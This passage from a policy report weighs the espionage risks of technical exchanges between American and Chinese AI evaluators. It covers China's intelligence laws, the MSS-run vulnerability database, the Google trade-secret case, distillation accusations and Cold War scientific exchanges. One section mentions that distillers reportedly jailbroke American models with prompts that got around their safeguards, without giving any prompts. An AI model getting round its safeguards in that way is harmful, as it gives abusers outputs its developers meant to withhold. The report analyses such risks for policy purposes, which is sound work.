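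The rules alone don't show what happens in practice. The MSS notifies listed organizations in writing, but it is not publicly clear whether CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory has received a notice. There is some evidence specific to AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterward whom they had met.

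American officials have similar obligations. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Foreign Travel Briefing Program*, staff with access to classified information, or in jobs eligible for it, must have a security briefing before they go to China. The department's *Foreign Travel Requirements Cheat Sheet* (2025) defines a debrief as collecting information about a trip to assess whether adversaries targeted the traveler. Staff must have a debrief after official travel if the security office asks for one, even if they have no clearance. CAISI is part of the department, so its testers would probably face much the same questions after returning from Shenzhen as their Chinese counterparts.

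Americans can resist government demands for information more easily than their Chinese counterparts can. Tanner notes that companies and foundations have sued the US government over such demands, while the Chinese intelligence law provides no procedure for suspending an improper one.

### The evaluation center inside the MSS

There is no public evidence that any of the scientists who lead CnAISDA is an intelligence officer. According to the official list that Sheehan reproduces, the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator and a Party foreign affairs body, but such a list would not reveal an officer under cover.

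An evaluator can also work with the MSS without belonging to it. Article 12 of the intelligence law lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with individuals and entrust work to them. The aviation specialists who worked with Xu Yanjun helped the MSS in this way.

But the MSS does have technical evaluators. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) is an office of the MSS, though it sounds like a natural partner for CAISI. It tests the security of information technology and runs a public database of software flaws, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security. In November 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the center and the database had the same telephone numbers and were on the same floor of the same building. A later study by the security company Bitsight, *Red Vulns Rising*, also describes the database as run by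 CNITSEC and overseen by the MSS.

A public database of flaws helps defenders learn what to repair. An intelligence service may prefer that they not know about a flaw, because its hackers can use it until defenders fix it. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* looked for signs of this conflict by comparing the MSS's database with the US National Vulnerability Database, maintained by CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

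The comparison covered 17,940 flaws that both databases published between September 2015 and September 2017. The Chinese database was usually faster, taking 13 days on average against 33 for the American one. But it was slowest to publish the most serious flaws, which the American database published fastest. Recorded Future picked out 268 flaws that the American database had published within six days and the Chinese one only after more than 28. About 43% of these were highly serious, compared with roughly a third of all flaws.

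Some individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. Microsoft announced a group of flaws on 11 April 2017. The Chinese database published two minor ones after 36 days and the more serious ones after 57. During that delay, researchers reported that a suspected Chinese hacking group was using one of the serious flaws against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. In a group of Cisco flaws from the same month, the minor ones appeared in the database after 42 days and the rest after 148.

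Another of the study's arguments is weaker. Recorded Future examined 32 flaws exploited by Chinese state-linked groups' malware and found that the American database had published 31 of them before the Chinese database did. It took this as a sign of MSS interference. But the American database was also first with 11 of 13 flaws exploited by a group linked to the NSA, so it may be quicker with flaws that hackers are known to use. The Chinese database had also published 30 of the 32 within six days, which is a short time for a deliberate cover-up.

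Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reported in March 2018 that the database's staff had since changed the original publication dates. iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them* reported that the changes affected at least 267 flaws. This strengthens the suspicion, because staff would have had little reason to change the dates if the delays came from an innocent backlog. Still, the evidence is circumstantial and covers only one database up to 2018, and no insider has explained how decisions there were made.

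### The 48-hour rule

Until 2021, the Chinese government relied mostly on voluntary reports of security flaws. Since September of that year, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in products they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares these reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. The partners with access to CNCERT's own database include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security bureau responsible for this work.

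The ministry enforced the rule in December 2021, when it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not told the ministry about a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used software library.

Cary and Del Rosso also found 151 security companies that supply flaws directly to the MSS. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. American agencies also keep some flaws secret, but according to Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*, the US process for deciding whether to do so generally favors disclosure.

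This creates a specific danger for an exchange on hacking tests. Suppose an American shows a Chinese researcher the log of a test in which a model broke into a practice network using a previously unknown flaw in ordinary office software. The researcher recognizes the flaw, and her laboratory runs the same software. If the rule applies to the laboratory, it has 48 hours to report the flaw, and the MSS could learn of it before the manufacturer has fixed it. This would be true even if the researcher cared only about safety. It is the best example of how compulsion alone can justify the objection, even when no participant is a spy. The Americans can avoid the danger fairly easily by discussing only tests with planted or already repaired flaws.

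### Which AI evaluators have security ties

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* names no MSS body or military university among CnAISDA's members. Some evaluators inside and outside the association do have links to the security services or the armed forces, though these links vary widely.

| Body | CnAISDA member? | Place in the state | Known link |
|---|---|---|---|
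| CAICT | Yes | Under the industry ministry | The ministry collects flaws that can reach the MSS |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Yes | Under the industry ministry | Testing and other services for the military industry |
| CNCERT | No | Under the internet regulator | Shares flaws with partners that include an MSS office |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | No | State-backed research institute | Close links to the military |
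| CNITSEC | No | Part of the MSS | Runs the MSS's database of flaws |

CAICT's link is indirect, because a ministry's cybersecurity staff may have little to do with its AI testers. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) recommended CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory as evaluation partners. They judged Peng Cheng Laboratory less suitable because of its military links, even though its director has warned about severe AI accidents.

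CNCERT is the awkward case because the people best qualified to discuss thresholds for dangerous models may work beside people who send software flaws to the MSS. CNCERT helped to write China's main framework of AI risks, and it belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which Sheehan considers the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing and standards. Sheehan adds that the MSS takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, so it would have an obvious case for joining any talks that covered hacking.

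There appears to be no public evidence that the MSS directs the evaluators at Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. That is only mildly reassuring, since the MSS and the institutions would both keep such an arrangement secret.

Connections between institutions can also mislead. Cary and Del Rosso link a cybersecurity school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to military hacking campaigns. The same university's website carries a report on AI safety as a global public good, and Xue Lan of CnAISDA led the drafting. That is no evidence that Xue works with military hackers. Joint papers with military universities are better evidence of a working relationship, though they don't show that a co-author takes orders.

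### Authority and sincerity

Supporters of an exchange can reply that ties to the state are the reason for holding official talks. A Chinese professor with no connection to the government couldn't change how China tests its models. According to Sheehan, the Chinese experts who are best at dealing with Americans often have little power, and the powerful ones often lack the experience or desire to deal with foreigners. If Washington insisted on independent counterparts, it would mostly meet experts with little power, whom it can already meet through unofficial talks.

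This reply answers the objection that Chinese participants are employed by the state. It doesn't answer the objections that they could be compelled to share information or debriefed after an exchange, because a counterpart with more authority probably also reports to more people.

Supporters also point out that several Chinese scientists worried about AI before their government showed much interest, so they were evidently not just repeating official policy. Andrew Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and has briefed the UN Security Council. According to Sheehan, experts invested in safety began pressing the government to set up an AI safety institute in 2024, which led to CnAISDA.

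The Chinese participants' sincere concern about AI makes it more likely that the talks are about safety and that good ideas reach Chinese leaders, but it does much less to protect secrets. A scientist who fears AI can still receive a visit from the Ministry of State Security, and might even tell Chinese developers about an American technique to help them find dangers.

### Beijing's own fears

Chinese officials have similar suspicions about contact with foreigners. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese security researchers from traveling to hacking contests abroad, where they had been winning large prizes by demonstrating flaws in common software. The head of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, said the same year that such flaws were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. In 2025 the authorities issued travel warnings to AI experts because they feared the experts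 might reveal confidential information about China's progress.

Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime. Given that view, the MSS may well consider foreign discussions of Chinese models part of its job.

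A Chinese counterintelligence officer could easily make the critics' case against the American delegation. Its members would be government employees, and their security office could order a debrief. Some might know people at the NSA, and CAISI publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models. Such suspicions could protect American secrets to some extent, because a nervous Chinese participant will probably avoid questions that look like spying, but they would also make that participant less willing to say anything useful.

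### Choosing a counterpart

No official Chinese counterpart will be independent of the state, so rejecting everyone with state ties means rejecting the dialogue. It is more useful to ask which body should discuss which subject. Sheehan notes that the United States can't decide this alone. China will choose its own delegates, and the United States can only negotiate over them.

CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are reasonable choices for discussing how to score evaluations and report results, because both do this work and the Americans would lose little if the MSS learned everything they said. The Cyberspace Administration is better placed to discuss which results should delay a model's release, since it can write the answer into Chinese rules. Its delegation might include CNCERT, in which case the Americans should not discuss unpatched software flaws.

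The case for refusing CNITSEC and Peng Cheng Laboratory is much stronger. In an exchange with CNITSEC, the Americans would be explaining their methods directly to an intelligence service, and they could probably learn most of what it knows about testing AI from other sources. They should also ask for delegates' names and employers well in advance, because an official could easily mistake an "evaluation center" for China's counterpart to CAISI.

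## Documented AI theft and military-linked research

People who distrust Chinese evaluators usually cite past incidents. A Google engineer copied the company's AI secrets while planning a business in China, Chinese companies allegedly trained their models on answers from American models, and American scientists wrote papers with colleagues at Chinese defense universities. Each case involved a different channel. Past theft by employees is a good reason to watch employees, but it counts against official meetings only if a meeting would open the same channel or a similar one.

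### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in California as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on data centers in which thousands of chips train a single AI model together. According to The Wire China's account of his trial, a recruiter in China began messaging him in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to several companies that turned him down, and then to Rongshu, a Beijing startup whose chairman, Yuan Ye, was looking for a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to Yuan in May 2022, and a month later Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

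Ding began copying material in the same month as that first call. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors called 105 of the documents trade secrets.

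The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the contents of those documents, none of which concerned how to test a model. The documents described Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, and its systems built on the graphics chips that most AI companies use. They also described a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

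The two sides disagreed about the files' value. Prosecutors said the files would let Ding skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. His lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A defense expert thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce the system, or even parts of it, from the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone.

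A Chinese employer would also have gained Ding's knowledge of how the system worked. In August 2022 Yuan asked him about an internal Google library and suggested he tell Rongshu's engineers about it at a meeting the following week. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. This conversation is closer than the copied files to what critics fear from a technical exchange, although Yuan was a prospective employer, not an official counterpart.

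Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company called Zhisuan. That November he presented it to investors in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that trains and funds startups. One slide listed prospective customers, including CAICT, the industry ministry's institute that tests AI models. Founders can list almost any organization as a prospective customer, and there is no public evidence that CAICT received anything from Google. Still, the slide shows that AI infrastructure companies may seek customers among the institutions that American evaluators might meet.

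### The verdict and what the judge threw out

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

The half of that verdict that convicted Ding of economic espionage was overturned, but his convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. They relied largely on what he did in autumn 2023, when he looked for business with state-controlled organizations and applied to a talent recruitment program in Shanghai. But he had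 finished uploading the files in April 2023. Judge Vince Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts on 20 August and let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, which found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Chhabria thought the evidence from late 2023 suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

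On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

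The US government has continued to treat the case as a national security matter. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The department could therefore act without showing that Ding had worked for Beijing. Its accusation against MiraclePlus is somewhat at odds with the prosecutors' case at trial, which alleged that Ding had deceived the firm as well as Google, by inventing a reference from a Google vice president.

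On the public evidence, Ding was an insider who stole for his own business, though some critics have described the case as an intelligence operation. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on China that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had sparked Ding's thefts. His written testimony, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), cites the Justice Department's statement on the verdict, but that statement mentions no such encounter. The case supports stricter monitoring inside AI companies, but we can learn rather little from it about what the MSS would do with a meeting of evaluators.

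### How distillation works

The largest accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. For example, a Chinese developer that wants its model to write better programs might send a million programming problems to an American model, run the programs that come back, discard those that fail, and train its own model on the rest. The developer never sees the American model's weights, but it gets some of the benefit of the training that produced them while paying only for the answers.

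Distillation is an ordinary technique, and American companies permit some uses of it. They object to developers who break their terms of service and hide who they are. According to Mahmood, OpenAI told the House committee in a memo of 12 February that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were running sophisticated distillation operations, some of which used its models to supply answers, filter training data and stand in for human raters. OpenAI reported similar behavior from some university research laboratories and from Russia.

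Later that month, Anthropic reported finding about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company looking at one account at a time might see nothing strange. The advocacy group Coalition for a Prosperous America later reported a similar accusation against Alibaba.

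### Washington's response in April 2026

On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published an investigation called *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* and held the hearing at which Mahmood testified. The committee's summary, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), lists four findings: China remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment, lawfully bought large numbers of advanced AI chips, smuggled others, and used fraud on an industrial scale to extract abilities from American models. The summary recommends four bills that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, chips and remote access to computing, but it recommends nothing about meetings between scientists.

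A week later Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, sent a memo on distillation to the heads of federal agencies. In it he promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, develop defenses with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios wrote that the distillers used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbroke the models with prompts that got around their safeguards.

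Kratsios's memo attributes the campaigns to foreign entities "principally based in China", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. That phrase covers private companies and doesn't imply that the Chinese government directed them. Mahmood goes further and calls the same activity "state-backed". The difference matters here, as it did in Ding's trial, because a company's cheating to improve its product isn't evidence of how an intelligence service would treat a diplomatic meeting.

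Just Security's article also describes the other steps taken that week. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify who carried out such attacks and would authorize sanctions. Two days later, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

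### How strong the distillation evidence is

The accusations come mostly from the companies whose models Chinese developers allegedly copied. Those companies hold the account records and also compete with the accused. Their figures may still be right, and the White House says it has its own information. But the article in Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese laboratory relies on distillation. Sixteen million exchanges could be the foundation of a model or a small addition to other training data.

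Mahmood argues indirectly that distillation matters a great deal. Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady seven months or so, and he thinks copying would naturally produce such a regular gap, while independent invention would be very unlikely to. The pattern is suggestive, but Chinese developers also read American papers, hire people who have worked in the United States and try to match the American products their customers admire. These practices could also explain a steady gap, and a shortage of chips would help keep it open. Mahmood himself says it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

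Chinese academics have responded mainly by questioning Washington's motives. An analysis from Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open models. This is probably partly true, since American companies gain if Washington restricts their rivals, but Washington's motives don't settle whether the 24,000 accounts were fraudulent.

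Developers distill models through online services that American companies sell to the public. A Chinese developer needs accounts and money to do this, and would gain nothing from sending a delegate to a meeting in Shenzhen. Supporters of an exchange can cite the distillation accusations as evidence that an exchange would do little additional harm. If Chinese companies can already put millions of questions to American models, a talk on how to score a test adds little to what they know about those models.

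Jailbreaking is the exception, because CAISI's staff may know prompts that still defeat the safeguards on American models. A distiller could use such a prompt to get answers that the model normally refuses to give. A distiller who knew how companies recognize fraudulent accounts could also avoid detection. American delegates should discuss neither subject, and they can leave both out without damaging a session on scoring or reporting.

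Distillation is also an argument for technical exchanges. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that it lets foreign actors deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models. If capable Chinese models are reaching the public without safeguards, Washington has a stronger interest in Chinese evaluators who can detect the missing safeguards before release.

### Papers with co-authors from defense institutions

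Critics also cite joint research, most of which is legal and openly published. In September 2024 the select committee and the House education committee published *CCP on the Quad*, a report on American universities. The committees counted nearly 9,000 papers that had funding from the Pentagon or US intelligence agencies and at least one co-author from a Chinese institution. More than 2,000 of these had a co-author from what the committees called China's defense research and industrial base.

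*Fox in the Henhouse*, the select committee's report of September 2025, looked only at Pentagon funding between June 2023 and June 2025. It found about 1,400 papers with Chinese co-authors, more than half of which involved defense-linked institutions. A third report in December 2025 found more than 4,300 papers from the same two years that involved researchers funded by the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. About half of those papers had links to China's defense sector.

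The committee counted papers as linked based on the institutions involved, not the papers' contents. Its category includes weapons companies and military institutes, but also large universities that do civilian research alongside defense work. Among these are the seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of which hosted the GE engineer whom Xu Yanjun tried to recruit. A chemist's paper on batteries from such a university would count the same as a paper on missile guidance. The share of linked papers was under a quarter in the first report and over half in the second, but the reports covered different periods and funders, so the increase is not good evidence of a trend.

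The universities named in the 2024 report rejected its criticism. The University of California, Berkeley, said its researchers did only work whose results they published openly around the world. Georgia Tech said that nobody had conducted research at its Shenzhen institute or transferred technology through it. It had already announced that it was leaving the partnership. Some Pentagon officials also told the committee that research should stay open if it was neither classified nor export-controlled.

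Chinese engineers could have read the finished paper without a Chinese co-author, so openness is a good answer to objections about published results. It is a weaker answer to objections about the months of work before publication, when co-authors see failed experiments and learn which equipment matters and who is talented. Collins's laser builders needed that sort of contact to succeed. The committee's counts don't measure how much of it happened, because a listed co-author might have spent a year in the same laboratory or exchanged a few emails.

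Exchanging testing practices involves much less shared work than a research project. A joint test that led to a joint paper would be closer to the pattern the committee describes. In that case, the US government could reasonably apply the committee's distinction by declining to work with institutions that develop weapons.

### Losses by channel

| Channel | Best-documented AI example | Known state role |
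|---|---|---|
| Insider | Ding's copying of about 14,000 pages at Google | Judge found too little evidence of intent to benefit the government |
| Remote access | More than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through fraudulent accounts | White House blames entities based in China |
| Co-authorship | About 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers in two years, only some of them related to AI | Many co-authors worked at state institutions with defense links |
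| Official exchange | No publicly known case | None |

Mahmood told the committee that compromised insiders and weak cybersecurity were the most serious routes for stealing from American AI companies. He gave the example of a Chinese espionage group that had sent deceptive, personalized emails to OpenAI's staff. He did not include official talks in that ranking. The closest thing to such a meeting in the wider record is Xu's approach to GE's engineer, which involved a private visit.

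The empty row is weaker evidence that official exchanges are safe than it looks, because the United States and China have barely held any on AI. Suppose they had held three, each with a 50% chance of leaking something valuable, and that only one leak in ten became public. Each meeting would then have a 5% chance of producing a known leak, and the chance of no known leaks from all three would be 0.95³, or about 86%. The public record would probably show no leaks even if the meetings were quite dangerous. Older exchanges with the Soviet Union and China, on nuclear science and other fields, offer a longer record to learn from.

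Ding's case also shows that detection can depend heavily on luck. Google first noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator, apparently unaware that Ding was in China, called him and asked whether he was looking for another job. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. He had already uploaded the 14,000 pages when the investigator closed the case.

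Google's monitoring software was unlikely to detect the copying. It recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and because Ding pasted text into his notes, the copies lacked the author names and folder locations that the software checked for. While he was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office. Google found out only in late December, when someone outside the company told it about his presentation in Beijing. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight back to China.

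A thief who avoided public appearances might not have been caught. The known insider cases therefore probably overrepresent people who copied files in bulk and then drew attention to it, and underrepresent those who left quietly with what they could remember. Prosecutors also prefer cases with documents they can show a jury, which further skews the sample.

Some of the other channels are easier to see than others. Co-authorship is the easiest to count because papers list their authors' names and employers, so it can look like a bigger problem than channels that do more harm. Distillation leaves records with companies that have reasons to publicize it. Theft by hacking may leave no trace that the victim recognizes. Mahmood repeats a claim by unnamed industry insiders that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but there is no public proof of this.

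A leak at an official meeting would be among the hardest to detect. If an American tester explained an unpublished technique over dinner, no software would record it, and the tester might not realize it mattered. Prosecutors would rarely have a crime to charge. The most likely sign of the leak would be a Chinese laboratory solving a problem a little earlier than expected, which American analysts could explain in many other ways.

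## What the US–Soviet scientific exchanges leaked

The United States exchanged scientists with the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, while Soviet intelligence ran a huge program to collect Western technology. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, tried to work out how much had leaked through American science. Intelligence agencies showed their most secret evidence to six of the panel's members. The panel's report is probably the best available study of what leaks through scientific contact between rivals, though it has serious gaps.

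### How the exchanges worked

Regular exchanges grew out of the Geneva summit of 1955. The two governments signed the first agreement in January 1958. Historians usually call it the Lacy–Zarubin agreement after its negotiators, the American diplomat William Lacy and the Soviet ambassador Georgy Zarubin. It covered culture and education as well as science and technology, and the governments renewed it every two years until 1973.

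According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, the State Department proposed an exchange of 100 junior scholars a year without checking whether American universities could manage it.

Two programs were especially important for science. From 1959 the American and Soviet academies of sciences exchanged established researchers, often for several months, and each academy chose whom it sent. The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), a private American organization, oversaw the other program, which was for graduate students and young faculty.

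At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the US and Soviet governments added separate agreements on cooperation in particular fields, including one on science and technology. That agreement soon covered 12 or 13 topics, one of which, energy, had eight or nine subtopics, each with its own working group. The CIA's *Informal History*, an account of the agency's part in the exchanges, complains that officials discussed the agreements of the 1970s only after they were signed, when changing them was much harder, although officials had argued for more than two years before 1958 about how to handle exchanges safely. The AI dialogue has started in a similar way, since the US and Chinese governments announced it before they had publicly settled who would attend.

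Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), the six panel members with access to the secret evidence, wrote in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that by 1982 several thousand Soviet visitors a year were coming to the United States on exchanges. They reported that a small percentage of all these visitors had known links to Soviet intelligence, and that intelligence tasks were significantly more common among those on scientific exchanges.

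### Engineers in return for historians

The Soviet participants were mostly natural scientists and engineers, many of them in applied fields, while many of the Americans were historians and other humanities scholars. A Soviet engineer might learn to make better missile parts during a year in an American semiconductor laboratory, while an American who spent the year in a Leningrad archive might come home with an excellent book.

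The CIA made this complaint in an April 1982 paper, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). Soviet and East European visitors wanted to study computers, lasers, semiconductors and other subjects with military uses. In each of the previous two years, reviewers had found more than a third of 50 proposals for the IREX program completely unacceptable because of the technology the United States might lose. The CIA's main example was a Soviet scientist who had joined American research on fuel-air explosives, weapons that release a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. The agency was almost certain he went home to work on related weapons, but the paper gives no evidence of what he did there.

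The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* also argues that American scientific literature was so large that Soviet officials had trouble telling from journals alone which lines of research were most promising, but a visitor could find out by talking to the researchers. This resembles the fear that an American AI tester would tell a Chinese colleague which published techniques are worth trying.

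Americans had argued about this from early on, even inside the CIA. In the agency's own journal, Amos Wylie described Soviet visitors as dedicated communists who followed a plan for collecting scientific intelligence. In *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, McGrath replied that the program's broader aims justified accepting a slight scientific advantage for Moscow.

Deutch and colleagues agreed that more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back. They thought this was roughly what to expect when a scientifically stronger country opens its laboratories to a weaker one, whether or not anyone is spying. The exchange was considerably more balanced between senior scientists than junior ones, which is a good argument for sending experienced people to meetings and insisting that the other side do the same.

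### How COMEX screened visitors

The Committee on Exchanges (COMEX), an interagency intelligence committee, had advised the State Department on proposed visits since the 1950s, under various names. It was supposed to get as much intelligence as possible from the exchanges while limiting what the United States lost, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The military separately advised the State Department on whether a visitor's itinerary would bring them into contact with Pentagon-funded work. The FBI was responsible for catching spies.

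COMEX let most visits go ahead with little trouble. It formally reviewed about 70 of every 1,000 programs it screened. It judged that roughly 23 of those posed a significant risk of losing technology and that perhaps 35 raised some concern. Even then, the government usually asked for changes to the program or itinerary instead of refusing the visit. IREX proposals were unacceptable much more often, probably because of that program's long research stays and the fields its Soviet applicants chose.

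Letters in the panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), give an example of such changes. In 1981 the Soviet academy proposed a three-month visit by Mikhail Gololobov, a researcher at a Moscow chemistry institute. He would work mainly at Purdue University and briefly visit four other universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The State Department approved him on condition that MIT keep him away from genetic engineering and from research on nutrition and food supplements. It also barred him from seeing, reading or hearing about anything the Pentagon had funded at any of the universities.

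The nutrition scientist who was to host Gololobov at MIT called the idea "so outrageous as to be incredible". MIT's provost told the National Academy of Sciences that the university could not accept or enforce the restrictions. By then the argument was partly theoretical, because the academy had rearranged the trip so that Gololobov would spend all three months at Purdue.

The University of Minnesota had a similar dispute over Qi Yulu, a Chinese visitor studying computer science. The State Department suggested that Qi see no source code or unpublished government-funded research, and it wanted notice before he visited any research facility. The university's president replied that he could either confine Qi to the student union or contact Washington several times a day. The department then said it had meant only to start a conversation.

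These universities could refuse because they employed the scientists. CAISI's testers work for the Commerce Department, which can tell them what not to discuss. An official AI exchange would therefore be easier to control than most of the visits COMEX screened, if someone who understands the subject writes the instructions.

### The Farewell documents and the CIA's papers

The best evidence on the Soviet side came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 KGB documents on the collection of Western technology. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him in the summer of 1981, according to Weiss's *Duping the Soviets*.

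According to the documents, Soviet weapons designers asked for a particular Western machine or paper, and the Military-Industrial Commission decided what it was worth. The KGB, military intelligence or another agency then tried to get it. One order offered more than 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, for papers on the American space shuttle's control system.

*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the Office of the Secretary of Defense's unclassified update of the CIA's paper, draws on this material. It reports separately on the Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which worked mainly in the open, at universities, conferences and business meetings. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, these three bodies helped to satisfy about 20% of the orders that collectors filled completely. But they supplied only about 5% of the acquisitions that the Soviets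 considered most significant, while intelligence services had a part in about 90% of them.

The 5% does not measure how much leaked through scientific exchanges. The three bodies also collected material unrelated to exchanges, which would make the true figure lower. But KGB officers sometimes posed as members of academic exchanges, and what they obtained would presumably count toward the KGB's share. The same paper says some Soviet collectors at Western universities were also looking for scientists to recruit.

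The National Academies' later *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. It also found that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and did not appear to be catching up.

A secret version of the CIA's first paper, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), mentions an East European intelligence service that regularly invited American professors to teach at its country's universities so it could choose which ones to recruit. A defector from the service said it often didn't have to recruit American scientists because they were "so talkative". Those professors went abroad by private invitation, as David Zheng did when he gave his talk in Nanjing.

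### Admiral Inman's warning

In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, told a large scientific meeting in Washington that researchers should agree to consider possible harm to national security before they began or published sensitive work. He warned that Congress might otherwise impose something stricter.

Four months later he gave the Senate figures that suggested scientists were a much smaller risk. In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), he said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily useful technology that the Soviets acquired from the West. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organizations, and only "a small percentage" came from direct exchanges between scientists and students. This is compatible with his earlier statement because he was worried about the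 future. He told the senators that Soviet bloc services had been paying more attention to universities and research centers since the late 1970s.

### What the Corson panel found

Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the National Academies' 19-member panel. The whole panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new interagency committee on technology transfer. The six members with the highest clearances, who included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the chemist John Deutch, met intelligence officials twice more and saw evidence from all sources.

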